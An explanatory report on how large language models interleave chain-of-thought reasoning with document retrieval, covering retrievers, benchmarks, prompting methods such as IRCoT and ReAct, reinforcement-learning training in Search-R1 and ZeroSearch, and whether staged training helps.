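# Interleaving Reasoning with Retrieval in Large Language Models, and Whether Staged Training Helps

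## The parts of a system that reasons and retrieves

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on patterns in its training text. It has no information from after that text was written and little on obscure subjects, and it can state falsehoods fluently. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it writes an answer. The simplest form, single-lookup retrieval, searches once, using the user's question as the query. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces a move from single-lookup retrieval to systems in which the model chooses when to search, writes its own queries, and reads each result before writing the next query. This alternation between reasoning and searching is called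 interleaved retrieval. The best way to train such a system is less settled, and one recurring proposal is to train it in stages.

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps as ordinary text before its answer. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so these steps influence what follows. They also create natural places to look something up. To do so, the model writes a query between two agreed markers. The surrounding software then stops the generation, runs the search and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues from there. Papers call the language model in this role the agent, the policy or the generator, but this report calls it the reasoner. A trajectory is one complete run, from the question through the reasoning, queries and retrieved passages to the answer.

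### The corpus and the retriever

The document collection, or corpus, is usually Wikipedia. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) took the English edition of 20 December 2018, removed tables and infoboxes, and split each article into 100-word blocks, each preceded by the article's title. This produced 21,015,324 passages. Many later experiments use the same 2018 snapshot. No language model can read 21 million passages per question, so a retriever selects the k most promising, called the "top k". In interleaved systems, k is often as small as three.

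Keyword retrieval ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The standard method, BM25, raises a passage's score for each query word it contains. Rare words add more than common ones, each repetition adds less than the last, and longer passages are marked down because they have more words that could match. An index that lists the passages containing each word makes the search fast. Keyword retrieval can miss a relevant passage that uses different words from the query. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of someone asking for the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* when the useful passage contains the phrase "the villain Sauron".

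Dense retrieval tries to compare texts by meaning. A neural network called an encoder turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, its embedding (768 numbers in Karpukhin and colleagues' system). A passage's score is the dot product of its embedding with the question's, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training raises this score for a question and a passage that answers it, and lowers it for the question and other passages, so that "bad guy" and "villain" can end up close together. The passage embeddings don't depend on the question, so their system can compute all 21 million in advance and store them in an index. When a question arrives, a second encoder embeds it, and the search returns the k passages with the highest scores. *RocketQA* (2020), another dense retriever, also keeps its two encoders separate so that passage embeddings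 can be computed in advance.

On a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found the answer in the top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions with embeddings and 59.1% with BM25. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2% for embeddings. They suspect this is partly because SQuAD's annotators wrote their questions after seeing the passage and so reused its words.

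Embeddings can also fail to separate things that a reader would tell apart. *GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which a reasoner had to find the birthplace of Walter W. Arndt, a scholar and translator. For five queries in a row, the top result was a German zoologist named Walter Arndt. The sixth query found the right man, but the run had no turns left and ended without an answer.

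The precomputed index takes storage and computing time, which matters a good deal for training. The text of the 2018 snapshot takes up about 14 gigabytes. Salemi and colleagues needed 70 gigabytes to store the index of E5, a small dense retriever, and 221 for that of a larger one with four billion parameters. Computing the embeddings on a high-end graphics processor took 3.2 hours for E5 and 62.4 for the larger retriever. If training changes the passage encoder, every stored embedding is out of date. Recomputing them after each of 200 training steps would take 640 processor-hours for the small retriever and about 12,500 for the large one. The index stays valid if training changes only the query encoder.

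Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retriever's candidates before they are passed to the reasoner. A common design is the cross-encoder, which reads the question and a passage together as one text and outputs a score. *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (2022) is one of the papers that use it. A cross-encoder can take into account how particular words in the question and passage relate, which comparing two separately computed embeddings cannot do. But it has to process each passage again for every new question, so it is practical only for a short list.

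### A question that needs two lookups

Bamboogle, one of the test sets below, includes the question "Who was president of the United States in the year that Citibank ..." This is a multi-hop question, meaning that the answer requires facts from several documents and one fact is needed to find the next. A single article is unlikely to give both the year Citibank was founded and the president at the time, so a system has to find the year before it can look up the president.

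*Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) includes a run in which a trained reasoner sent the whole question to the retriever as its query. All three retrieved passages concerned the bank or its parent company, Citigroup. They gave the founding date, 16 June 1812, but the presidents they named (Samuel Osgood, William Few and Peter Stagg) were presidents of the bank. The reasoner stopped there and answered "James Buchanan", who took office in 1857. It needed a second lookup that used the year 1812.

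A second reasoner in the same work had instructions to look up each entity separately and never to search for the entire question. It first searched for who founded Citibank and when, and found the year 1812 in the results. It then searched for the president of the United States in 1812, and the top passage described that year's election, in which the incumbent, James Madison, defeated DeWitt Clinton. It could not have made the second search first, because the question doesn't mention 1812.

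A model can recover from a poor first query. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang et al., 2025) shows two models answering the question of who was US president when Citibank was founded. One wrote two clear queries. The other started with the muddled query "president of united states citibank founded" and found the year but not the president. It wrote that the president was still missing, then searched again. Both models answered Madison.

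A wrong fact at the first step does more damage. The reasoner that Salemi and colleagues built searches the raw text for exact strings and doesn't rank the matches. It searched for "Citibank" together with "founded" and got a passage about a film company. It then tried 1863, a year it had supplied itself, and found that a forerunner of the bank had a charter from that year. It answered "Abraham Lincoln", who was president in 1863 but not when Citibank was founded. A different reasoner, using a dense retriever, got the Citibank article as its top result on the first attempt.

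*SearchSkill* (2026) gives a similar example, a question that requires identifying a city and then its first African American mayor. A single query for both facts can match a fact about some other "first mayor", which searching for each fact separately avoids. All of these runs are hand-picked illustrations, so controlled experiments are needed to measure how often interleaving corrects an answer.

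### Test sets and scores

Seven sets of questions recur throughout the research. The sizes below are those that Salemi and colleagues list for evaluation.

| Test set | Questions | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | 3,610 | Real queries to Google Search, with answers in Wikipedia |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | Questions by trivia enthusiasts; a single document usually suffices |
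| PopQA | 14,267 | Questions about little-known people and things, built from the fact database Wikidata |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | Multi-hop questions that need at least two Wikipedia articles |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 12,576 | Multi-hop questions built from Wikidata to follow an explicit chain of relations |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | Chains of single-hop questions, filtered so that shortcuts fail |
| Bamboogle | 125 | Multi-hop questions written by hand to defeat an ordinary search engine |

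Bamboogle is so small that one question changes the score by 0.8 percentage points. For a system that gets half the questions right, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so a lead of three or four points on Bamboogle alone is very weak evidence that one system is better. Comparisons also depend on which datasets supplied the training questions. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained on NQ and HotpotQA and tested on all seven datasets, so the other five measure how well the skill transfers. Song and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, so 2WikiMultiHopQA measures transfer for Search-R1 but not for their system.

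Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference, after the scoring program has removed capitals, punctuation and articles. It is harsh: "President James Madison" scores zero against "James Madison". F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × (shared words) ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

"President James Madison" scores 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.8. Because the formula only counts words, the wrong answer "James Buchanan" still earns 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.5 for sharing one word with the reference. Some papers also report looser scores. Song and colleagues count an answer as right if it contains the reference anywhere, and separately have another language model judge it.

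EM and F1 measure the performance of the whole system. Recall@k measures the retriever alone, as the share of the needed passages that appear in its first k results. The failed Citibank lookup returned three passages and supplied one of the two facts, so its recall@3 is one half. Karpukhin and colleagues use a related metric, top-k accuracy, which is the share of questions for which at least one of the k passages contains the answer. The same lookup scores zero on that metric because none of its passages mentions Madison. Papers sometimes call both metrics recall, although they can differ a lot on multi-hop questions.

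### How the parts learn

Supervised fine-tuning is learning by imitation. Someone collects example trajectories, written by people or generated by another model, and training makes the reasoner more likely to produce those same tokens. Good examples are expensive. Lin and colleagues add a more fundamental criticism, that imitation teaches which action tends to follow which context, regardless of whether the action led to a right answer.

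In reinforcement learning, the reasoner learns by trial and error. It writes several trajectories for the same question (five in Salemi and colleagues' experiments, sixteen in Song and colleagues'), a program scores each one, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring trajectories more likely. The formulas for this step vary, but the differences matter little for what follows. Jin and colleagues' system uses an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is an exact match. A retrieval reward gives credit for searching or for retrieving a passage that contains the answer. The update excludes the text of the retrieved passages because the reasoner did not write it.

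Reinforcement learning is popular here for a technical reason. Neural networks normally learn by tracing an error backwards through every calculation that led to it. As Jin and colleagues point out, that trace breaks off at the search, because picking three passages out of 21 million is a discrete choice, not a smooth calculation. Reinforcement learning can work from the final score alone, but that score doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. If a trajectory finds 1812 and then gets the second query wrong, the outcome reward is zero and the good first query gets no credit.

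The system has three trainable parts: the reasoner, the retriever and the reranker. Salemi and colleagues group existing systems by which parts are trained. Some systems train none of them and rely on instructions to the language model. Others, like Jin and colleagues' system, train the reasoner and keep the retriever frozen (its parameters don't change). Others train the reasoner along with the retriever or reranker.

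### Two meanings of staged training

"Staged training" refers to two different ideas, and evidence for one does not support the other. In both, each stage starts from the result of the previous one.

One form of staged training teaches the reasoner its skills one after another. Song and colleagues do this with two rounds of reinforcement learning. In the first, on 350 questions, a trajectory receives 0.5 for containing at least one search and 0.5 for following the required format, whether or not the answer is right. In the second, on 8,148 questions, the reward for searching is replaced by the F1 of the answer, with a deduction of 2 for a faulty format. The retriever stays the same throughout. Supervised fine-tuning on example trajectories before reinforcement learning, often called a "cold start", is also staging in this sense. Salemi and colleagues fine-tune their reasoner on 10,000 trajectories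 before starting reinforcement learning.

The other idea is to train the components in turn. An early example is ORQA, a single-lookup system from 2019, which Karpukhin and colleagues describe. Its first stage trained only the retriever, on the artificial task of finding the block of text that a given sentence came from. Its second stage used questions and answers to train the query encoder together with the reader, the model that extracts the answer from the retrieved text, while the passage encoder stayed frozen. Karpukhin and colleagues suspected that this left the passage embeddings worse than they could have been. Simultaneous training updates the reasoner and the retriever (or reranker) in the same run. Alternating training switches between them, freezing one while the other learns. Staged and simultaneous training can mix in practice, as in ORQA's second stage, which updates two parts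 at once.

For the Citibank question, staging the skills would mean rewarding the reasoner at first for searching at all, and only later for answering "James Madison". Staging the components would mean training the retriever to rank the Citibank article highest for a query about the founding year, then freezing the retriever and training the reasoner to write that query.

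## How language models alternate reasoning with document lookups

A capable language model can alternate reasoning with lookups without extra training if its input includes instructions and a few worked examples. The first such systems, from 2022, relied only on these. Later designs rely less on the prompt. They measure the model's uncertainty to decide when to search, fine-tune the model on examples of good searches, or let it learn by trial and error. Staged training does not apply to systems that rely only on prompting, but much of the training in systems that learn by trial and error can be done in stages.

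### Prompting

IRCoT (interleaved retrieval guided by chain-of-thought) uses the reasoning itself as the query. Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, describe this loop:

1. The software searches with the user's question and collects the top few paragraphs (between two and eight, depending on the setting).
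2. The reasoner reads the question, all the paragraphs collected so far and its own reasoning so far, and writes the next sentence. If it writes several, the software keeps only the first.
3. The software searches again, with that sentence as the query, and adds the new paragraphs to the collection, up to a limit of 15.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a sentence contains the words "answer is:" or the loop has run for eight steps.

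The model then answers the question in a new call, using the collected paragraphs. This worked better than taking the answer directly from the loop's reasoning.

One of the paper's examples asks in which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The article on the ride doesn't give the country. Once the model has written that Mack Rides built it, the next query includes the company's name and can find the country. With GPT-3 as the reasoning model, alternating reasoning with lookups retrieved at least 11 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single lookup on each of four test sets.

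IRCoT uses every sentence of the model's reasoning as a search query, so the model never has to learn to write queries. But this requires a search and a separate model call for each sentence, including sentences that need no evidence. False sentences also become queries and can misdirect the next search.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) separates thinking from searching. In the version built for multi-hop questions, the model writes a thought and then an action, and the software returns an observation. The model can choose from three actions. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a named Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page doesn't exist. "Lookup" returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, like a browser's find function. "Finish" submits the answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept the search tool weak so that the model would have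 to work out in words what to look for. They used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and its only guidance was six trajectories that the researchers had written by hand.

On HotpotQA, ReAct got 27.4% of answers exactly right. Removing the thoughts and keeping the actions lowered this to 25.7%, but chain-of-thought reasoning with no search scored 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read 200 trajectories, half from each method, to find out why. Made-up facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without search and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, often a loop in which the model repeated the same thought and action, and in another 23% the search returned nothing useful. Combining the methods scored highest, at 35.1%. When ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the combined system fell back on a majority vote among 21 chain-of-thought answers.

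*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ReAct's performance on AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and not on interleaving thoughts with actions. AlfWorld tests planning, so the result may not apply to document search, but it is still a reason for caution about any system whose search behaviour comes from six examples.

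Khot and colleagues describe Self-Ask, also from 2022, as a method that prompts the model to split a question into explicit sub-questions and answers each one with a call to Google's search service. For the Citibank question, the first sub-question would be "When was Citibank founded?" and the second would be "Who was president of the United States in 1812?"

*Search-o1* applies prompting to reasoning models, which have already learned through reinforcement learning to write very long chains of thought. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) used QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model with 32 billion parameters. On graduate-level science questions, the model wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times per answer on average, which they took as a sign of missing knowledge. Their prompt lets the model write a query at any point, and each query fetches ten web results.

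Web pages are long, and inserting them in full can disrupt the model's reasoning. Search-o1 therefore adds a step called Reason-in-Documents. In a separate generation, the same model reads the pages together with the query and the reasoning so far, and writes a short extract. Only the extract enters the main chain of thought. Li and colleagues compared this with a version in which the model saw short snippets and chose which pages to open in full. Averaged over four multi-hop test sets, exact match was 44.0% with the extracts and 41.8% with the other version.

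How well prompting works depends heavily on the model. When Jin and colleagues tried the Search-o1 method on a seven-billion-parameter model, it averaged 20.6% across their seven test sets, compared with 30.4% for single-lookup retrieval.

### Searching when the model is unsure

IRCoT searches after every sentence, whether or not a search is needed. ReAct and Search-o1 search when the model writes a search request. FLARE, from 2023, decides when to search based on the probability of each token, which the model already computes as it writes.

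*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) introduced FLARE and describes two versions of it. In one, a prompt encourages the model to write a search command when it needs information. In the better-known version, the model drafts the next sentence, and the system keeps the draft if every token's probability is above a threshold. Otherwise, the system searches and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. The search query can be the draft itself or, as *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes, the draft with its uncertain tokens masked out.

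If the model drafts "Citibank was founded in 1863" but gives the year a low probability, searching with the full sentence could favour documents about 1863. Removing the year leaves the query "Citibank was founded in", which targets the missing fact. *Evolve* (2026) notes that the advantage of looking ahead is that the query reflects what the model is about to write, whereas IRCoT's query reflects what the model has just written.

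If the model assigns a high probability to a false claim, such as the 1863 date, FLARE keeps the sentence without searching. FLARE also needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, adapt the idea to reasoning models, whose chains of thought can run to more than 12,000 tokens. Checking every token or sentence of such a chain is wasteful. Their system, ReaLM-Retrieve, makes one decision per reasoning step, meaning a complete inference, about 127 tokens long on average. A small classifier, which they trained on 2,847 chains that people had divided by hand, finds where each step ends. The system then computes an uncertainty score:

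uncertainty = 0.40 × U_verb + 0.35 × U_ent + 0.25 × U_cons

For U_verb, the system asks the model to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that its current conclusion is correct. U_ent is high when the document collection has sparse or ambiguous coverage of the people, places and things named in the step. For U_cons, the system samples three alternative continuations at important steps and measures how much they disagree. None of these measures requires token probabilities, but models that can't answer a question in the middle of their reasoning need a trained substitute for the confidence rating.

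A second small network takes the score, the reasoning so far and the record of earlier searches, and decides whether to search. Guo and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = F1 of the answer − λ₁ × number of searches − λ₂ × time spent searching

The penalty on searching, λ₁, fell from 0.5 to 0.1 during training. It started high so that the network would first learn which searches were most useful. This is a kind of staged schedule, but only for the network that controls when to search, because the reasoner stayed frozen.

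In one example, the model had to name the director of the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall fell. It recalled the year, 1989, with low uncertainty and did not search for it. It then searched once for the film and once for the director, whereas IRCoT made four searches on the same question.

On MuSiQue, with a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, ReaLM-Retrieve reached an F1 of 71.2 with 1.8 searches per question, while IRCoT reached 65.4 with 3.4. Its lead grew from 3.2 points on two-hop questions to 8.4 on four-hop ones. Replacing the uncertainty score with random values, while keeping the number of searches at 1.8, lowered F1 to 62.7. That is below IRCoT's score, so ReaLM-Retrieve's advantage depended on timing its searches well. Guo and colleagues attributed 31% of the full system's 847 failures to badly timed searches, which interrupted the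 model while it was still exploring approaches, and 43% to information missing from the collection.

The absolute scores are hard to reconcile with other work. Guo and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B-Preview, the model in Search-o1, and report that it answered 39.4% of MuSiQue questions exactly right, while Li and colleagues measured 9.0% for the same model on the same dataset. Neither test used retrieval, so differences in the retriever or the documents can't explain the gap. Different samples of questions or different prompts might, but a fourfold gap is large, and the results need to be replicated independently.

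### Learning from examples of good searches

Self-RAG, from 2023, builds the decision to search into the language model. Fine-tuning adds special "reflection tokens" to the model's vocabulary. According to *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, separate tokens signal that the model should retrieve, whether a passage supports the text, and whether the output is useful. The model writes these tokens as part of its answer, and the software acts on them. Self-RAG therefore learns from examples when it needs information, whereas FLARE infers the need from low token probabilities. Self-RAG requires fine-tuning the whole model, which rules out models whose parameters are not public.

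Examples of good searches are scarce because question sets such as HotpotQA supply questions and answers but not the queries that lead from one to the other. One solution is rejection sampling, in which developers have a model attempt each question, keep the attempts that reach the correct answer, and fine-tune on those.

Yao and colleagues used ReAct to generate trajectories, kept 3,000 that ended in a correct answer, and fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on them. With prompting alone, ReAct had been the worst of four methods on models with 8 and 62 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, it was the best, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model. So a small model that cannot learn interleaved search from a prompt can still learn it from a few thousand examples.

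CoRAG (chain-of-retrieval augmented generation), which Liang Wang and colleagues published in 2025, uses a graded filter. For each question, a model generates several chains of sub-questions, looks up each sub-question and writes a sub-answer. The system then measures how probable the known correct answer becomes once the model has read each chain, and keeps the chain that gives the highest probability. Fine-tuning on these chains trains the model to write the next sub-question, the sub-answers and the final answer. A chain that establishes the year 1812 and then looks up that year's president would make "James Madison" very probable, while one that retrieves three articles about the bank would not.

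Neither filter checks the steps themselves. A trajectory can reach the right answer through a lucky guess, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to copy its bad steps too. When Yao and colleagues read a sample of ReAct trajectories with correct answers, 6% contained made-up facts or reasoning. Rejection sampling also discards the failures, so the model can't learn from them.

### Learning by trial and error: Search-R1

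With reinforcement learning, the model also learns from its failed attempts. Jin and colleagues' Search-R1 is the most useful system to examine in detail because its training method is simple and many later experiments start from it.

The prompt contains no worked examples. It describes a format with four kinds of text, each between its own pair of markers:

| Text | Markers | Who writes it | Counts in the update |
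|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | "think" | Reasoner | Yes |
| Query | "search" | Reasoner | Yes |
| Retrieved passages | "information" | Retrieval software | No |
| Final answer | "answer" | Reasoner | Yes |

When the model finishes a query, the software pauses the model and inserts the top three retrieved passages between the "information" markers. When the model finishes an answer, the run ends. If it stops without finishing either, the software adds a note that the action was incorrect and the model should rethink. The limit is four actions per question.

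One of Jin and colleagues' test questions asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a women's fragrance named Curious. A model trained without search guessed Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The Search-R1 reasoner first searched for the fragrance and found Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for McComb's location, although it already had the answer. Jin and colleagues interpret this third search as self-verification, but it could equally have been unnecessary, since the reward does not discourage extra searches.

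#### The objective

Training looks for the reasoner parameters that maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π(y | x; R) ‖ π_ref(y | x; R) )

Here x is a question, y is a complete trajectory, π is the reasoner being trained, and R is the search engine. The outcome reward r(x, y) is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over questions and trajectories. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the reasoner has drifted from π_ref, a reference copy of itself, and discourages large changes that could damage the model's language. Its weight β is only 0.001.

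In ordinary reinforcement learning for language models, the model generates all the text that receives the reward. In π(y | x; R), the search engine R supplies part of that text, and every later token depends on what it returned. The reasoner therefore learns to write queries that work with this particular retriever, which stays frozen. If someone changes the retriever afterwards, the same queries may return different passages.

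#### Why the update skips retrieved text

The probability of a trajectory is a product with two kinds of factor:

P(y | x) = [product of π(token) over the tokens the reasoner wrote] × [product of R(passages | query) over the lookups]

Reinforcement learning raises the logarithm of this probability for good trajectories and lowers it for bad ones. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the terms for tokens the reasoner wrote depend on its parameters. Changing those parameters can't change which passages a frozen retriever returns for a given query. The correct update therefore includes a term for each token the reasoner wrote and none for the passages.

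Standard training software treats the whole trajectory as the model's output, including the retrieved passages. Jin and colleagues exclude those passages from the training signal with a mask, I(y_t), which is 1 for tokens the reasoner wrote and 0 for retrieved ones. Without the mask, a correct answer would also train the reasoner to write text like the retrieved passages, and a wrong answer would train it to avoid such text, even if the passages were relevant. With three passages per lookup, retrieved text can make up a large part of the trajectory.

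Masking still leaves the passages in the reasoner's input. They influence everything it writes next, and the update adjusts how it responds to them.

On a seven-billion-parameter model, average exact match over the seven test sets was 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it. On a three-billion-parameter model, the averages were 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it, although the unmasked version did slightly better on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison in *ZEROSEARCH* on a different three-billion-parameter model and found a smaller effect, 36.1% against 34.5%. The damage from leaving out the mask therefore varies a lot, but the mathematical case for masking doesn't depend on these numbers.

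#### From a reward to an update

A reward of 1 doesn't mean much alone. On an easy question, nearly every trajectory gets it. Training therefore uses the advantage, which measures how much better a trajectory did than expected. For each token the reasoner wrote, the update compares its probability under the new parameters with its probability under the old ones:

ρ = π_new(token) ÷ π_old(token)

It then maximises the average, over those tokens, of

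min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage and ε is 0.2. If A is positive, training makes the token more probable, and if A is negative, less probable. The "clip" function holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, so the reasoner gains nothing by moving a token's probability further than that in one update.

Two common algorithms share this formula and differ in how they obtain A. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the default in Search-R1, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual result with the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no second network. It compares each attempt's reward with those of the whole group of attempts at the same question:

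Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Take four attempts at the Citibank question:

- The first looks up the founding year and then the president, and answers "James Madison". Its reward is 1.
- The second searches once with the whole question and answers "James Buchanan". Its reward is 0.
- The third finds the year 1812 but writes a poor second query and answers wrongly. Its reward is 0.
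- The fourth starts with a muddled query, searches again and answers "James Madison". Its reward is 1.

The mean is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 for the first and fourth attempts, and (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1 for the second and third. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, gives +0.87 and −0.87.)

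Every token the reasoner wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. This update therefore makes the third attempt's good search for the founding year less likely and the fourth attempt's muddled first query more likely. Over thousands of questions, such errors should partly cancel out, because good queries lead to correct answers more often than bad ones do.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If only one of the four attempts had succeeded, its advantage would be +1.73, and the others would get −0.58 each. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the reasoner learns nothing from the question. This matters most at the start of training, when a weak reasoner may fail every attempt at a hard question. Song and colleagues' first stage gives the reasoner an easier goal to learn from by rewarding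 it just for searching in the right format.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, GRPO learned faster than PPO at first, but its reward collapsed after many steps. On the seven-billion-parameter base model (one without instruction training), PPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 35.0%. On the other three models compared, GRPO was ahead by about one point. GRPO's average score on the seven-billion base model fell as group size increased, from 41.0% with single attempts, where GRPO reduces to an older method named REINFORCE, to 36.3% with groups of three and 35.0% with groups of five. A comparison between two ways of training a search model can therefore depend on whether one of the runs became unstable.

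The seven-billion-parameter base model also learned in stages that no one had imposed. In the first 100 training steps, its responses became much shorter as it dropped filler and adapted to the required format. It then searched more and more often, its responses grew longer, and the reward rose sharply. Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a different model, where the number of turns fell sharply at first and then climbed along with the reward.

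### One model for the thoughts and the retrieval

All of these systems send the query to a separate retriever. RICHES instead uses a single language model to write both its thoughts and the text it retrieves (Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski, 2024, *From RAG to RICHES*).

One example asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model first writes a short note that it needs to find the actress in that role. It then opens a retrieval marker, after which it can only write text that appears word for word in the document collection. It produces a sentence stating that Shirley Temple played the part. Next it writes a note about Temple's government position, then produces a second sentence from the collection, which contains the answer, Chief of Protocol of the United States.

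The restriction applies at each token. An index of every string in the collection supplies the tokens that could come next, and the software sets the probability of all others to zero. The first few words may match something in the collection but lead to no suitable sentence, so RICHES keeps the ten most promising candidates open while it writes retrieved text. For its own notes, where the exact wording matters less, it takes the most probable next token. Retrieval worked best when the collection consisted of short, self-contained statements (256 million of them, averaging 11 words each).

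The model needs no extra training. With Google's PaLM 2-M, RICHES reached an F1 of 41.0 on HotpotQA, against 34.2 for a system in which the same model sent sub-questions to a separate dense retriever. Jain and colleagues also report a lead of 15 points, but this appears to compare a larger model running RICHES with the smaller one running the alternative. PaLM 2-M reached 39.1 with no retrieval, so most of its score with RICHES came from what it had memorised. In 52% of a sample of 50 failures, the collection contained the needed statement but the model failed to produce it. Staged training of a reasoner and a retriever does not apply to this design, because they are the same network.

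### Replacing the search engine during training

Reinforcement learning requires many searches. Sun and colleagues trained for 200 steps, with 64 questions per step and five attempts at each, which came to about 64,000 queries. A commercial service that returns Google results would charge $586.70 for them. Live search also returns pages of unpredictable quality, which makes training less stable.

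ZeroSearch replaces the search engine with a second language model, the simulator, that writes imitation search results. The researchers first had a model answer questions with a real search engine and collected the queries and documents. A language model judged whether each document contained enough information to answer its query, and labelled it useful or noisy. The researchers then fine-tuned the simulator to produce either kind. Switching between "useful" and "noisy" in its prompt changes the quality of the five short documents it writes.

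The reasoner trains much as in Search-R1, with the same format and the same masking, but the reward is F1 instead of exact match. Over the course of training, the probability of noisy documents rises:

pᵢ = p_start + (4^(i/m) − 1) ÷ 3 × (p_end − p_start)

where i is the current step and m the total number. For the seven-billion model, the probability starts at 0 and ends at 0.75. Halfway through, 4^0.5 is 2, so the probability is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 × 0.75 = 0.25. Most of the increase comes late, after the reasoner has had time to learn the format and the basic use of search.

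This schedule also stages training, but through the difficulty of the search results rather than the reward. Sun and colleagues compared it with a constant noise probability of 0.5. The rising schedule did better on both models they tried, scoring 34.5% to 32.6% on the first and 36.1% to 34.8% on the second. But its noise probability rose only from 0 to 0.25 for the first model and from 0.25 to 0.5 for the second, so the models on the rising schedule saw fewer noisy documents in total. The gain may come from less noise rather than from the order. A fairer test would use the same average amount of noise in both conditions.

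Renting processors to run a 14-billion-parameter simulator for the same 64,000 queries cost $70.80, about an eighth of the price of real searches. The smallest simulator, with three billion parameters, cost $17.70. Sun and colleagues then tested every trained reasoner with real Google results. A three-billion-parameter reasoner averaged 34.5% after training with the 14-billion-parameter simulator, 32.8% after training with Google, and 30.5% after training with the smallest simulator.

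The saving applies to live web search, whereas Jin and colleagues trained on a local copy of Wikipedia with their own retriever, which involves no fee per query. The simulator's prompt also includes the question and the correct answer, which no search engine receives. A vague query can therefore return a document that contains the answer, and the reasoner may get a reward for a query that would fail on the real web. The documents are also unreliable on other facts. In one example, the simulator correctly put Tom Dumoulin second in the 2018 Tour de France but listed Geraint Thomas, the winner, as third.

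## Experiments that switch interleaving off or replace the retriever

The systems described so far differ in model, prompt, retriever and document collection, often all at once, so comparing their scores reveals little about what any one part contributes. Controlled experiments change one part and hold the rest fixed. Some remove the interleaving, so the same model gets a single batch of passages and then answers. Others keep the interleaving and replace the retriever.

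### One lookup or several

Trivedi and colleagues ran the original comparison in 2022, testing IRCoT, which they developed, against a single lookup. Both methods used BM25 and could return at most 15 paragraphs, and the researchers tuned the number of paragraphs per lookup for each method on 100 practice questions. They then tested both methods on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and IIRC. Questions in IIRC start from one Wikipedia passage and need facts from the pages of people and things it mentions. The table gives the gains from interleaving in percentage points.

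| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: needed paragraphs found | +11.3 | +22.6 | +12.5 | +21.2 |
| GPT-3: answer F1 | +7.1 | +13.2 | +7.1 | no gain |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters): needed paragraphs found | +7.9 | +14.3 | +3.5 | +10.2 |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters): answer F1 | +9.4 | +15.3 | +5.0 | +2.5 |

On IIRC, IRCoT increased the share of evidence retrieved by 21 percentage points but did not improve GPT-3's answers. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 already knew the facts, since it did about as well on IIRC without retrieval. Overall, though, a three-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model with IRCoT outperformed GPT-3 with a single retrieval step, even though GPT-3 is 58 times larger.

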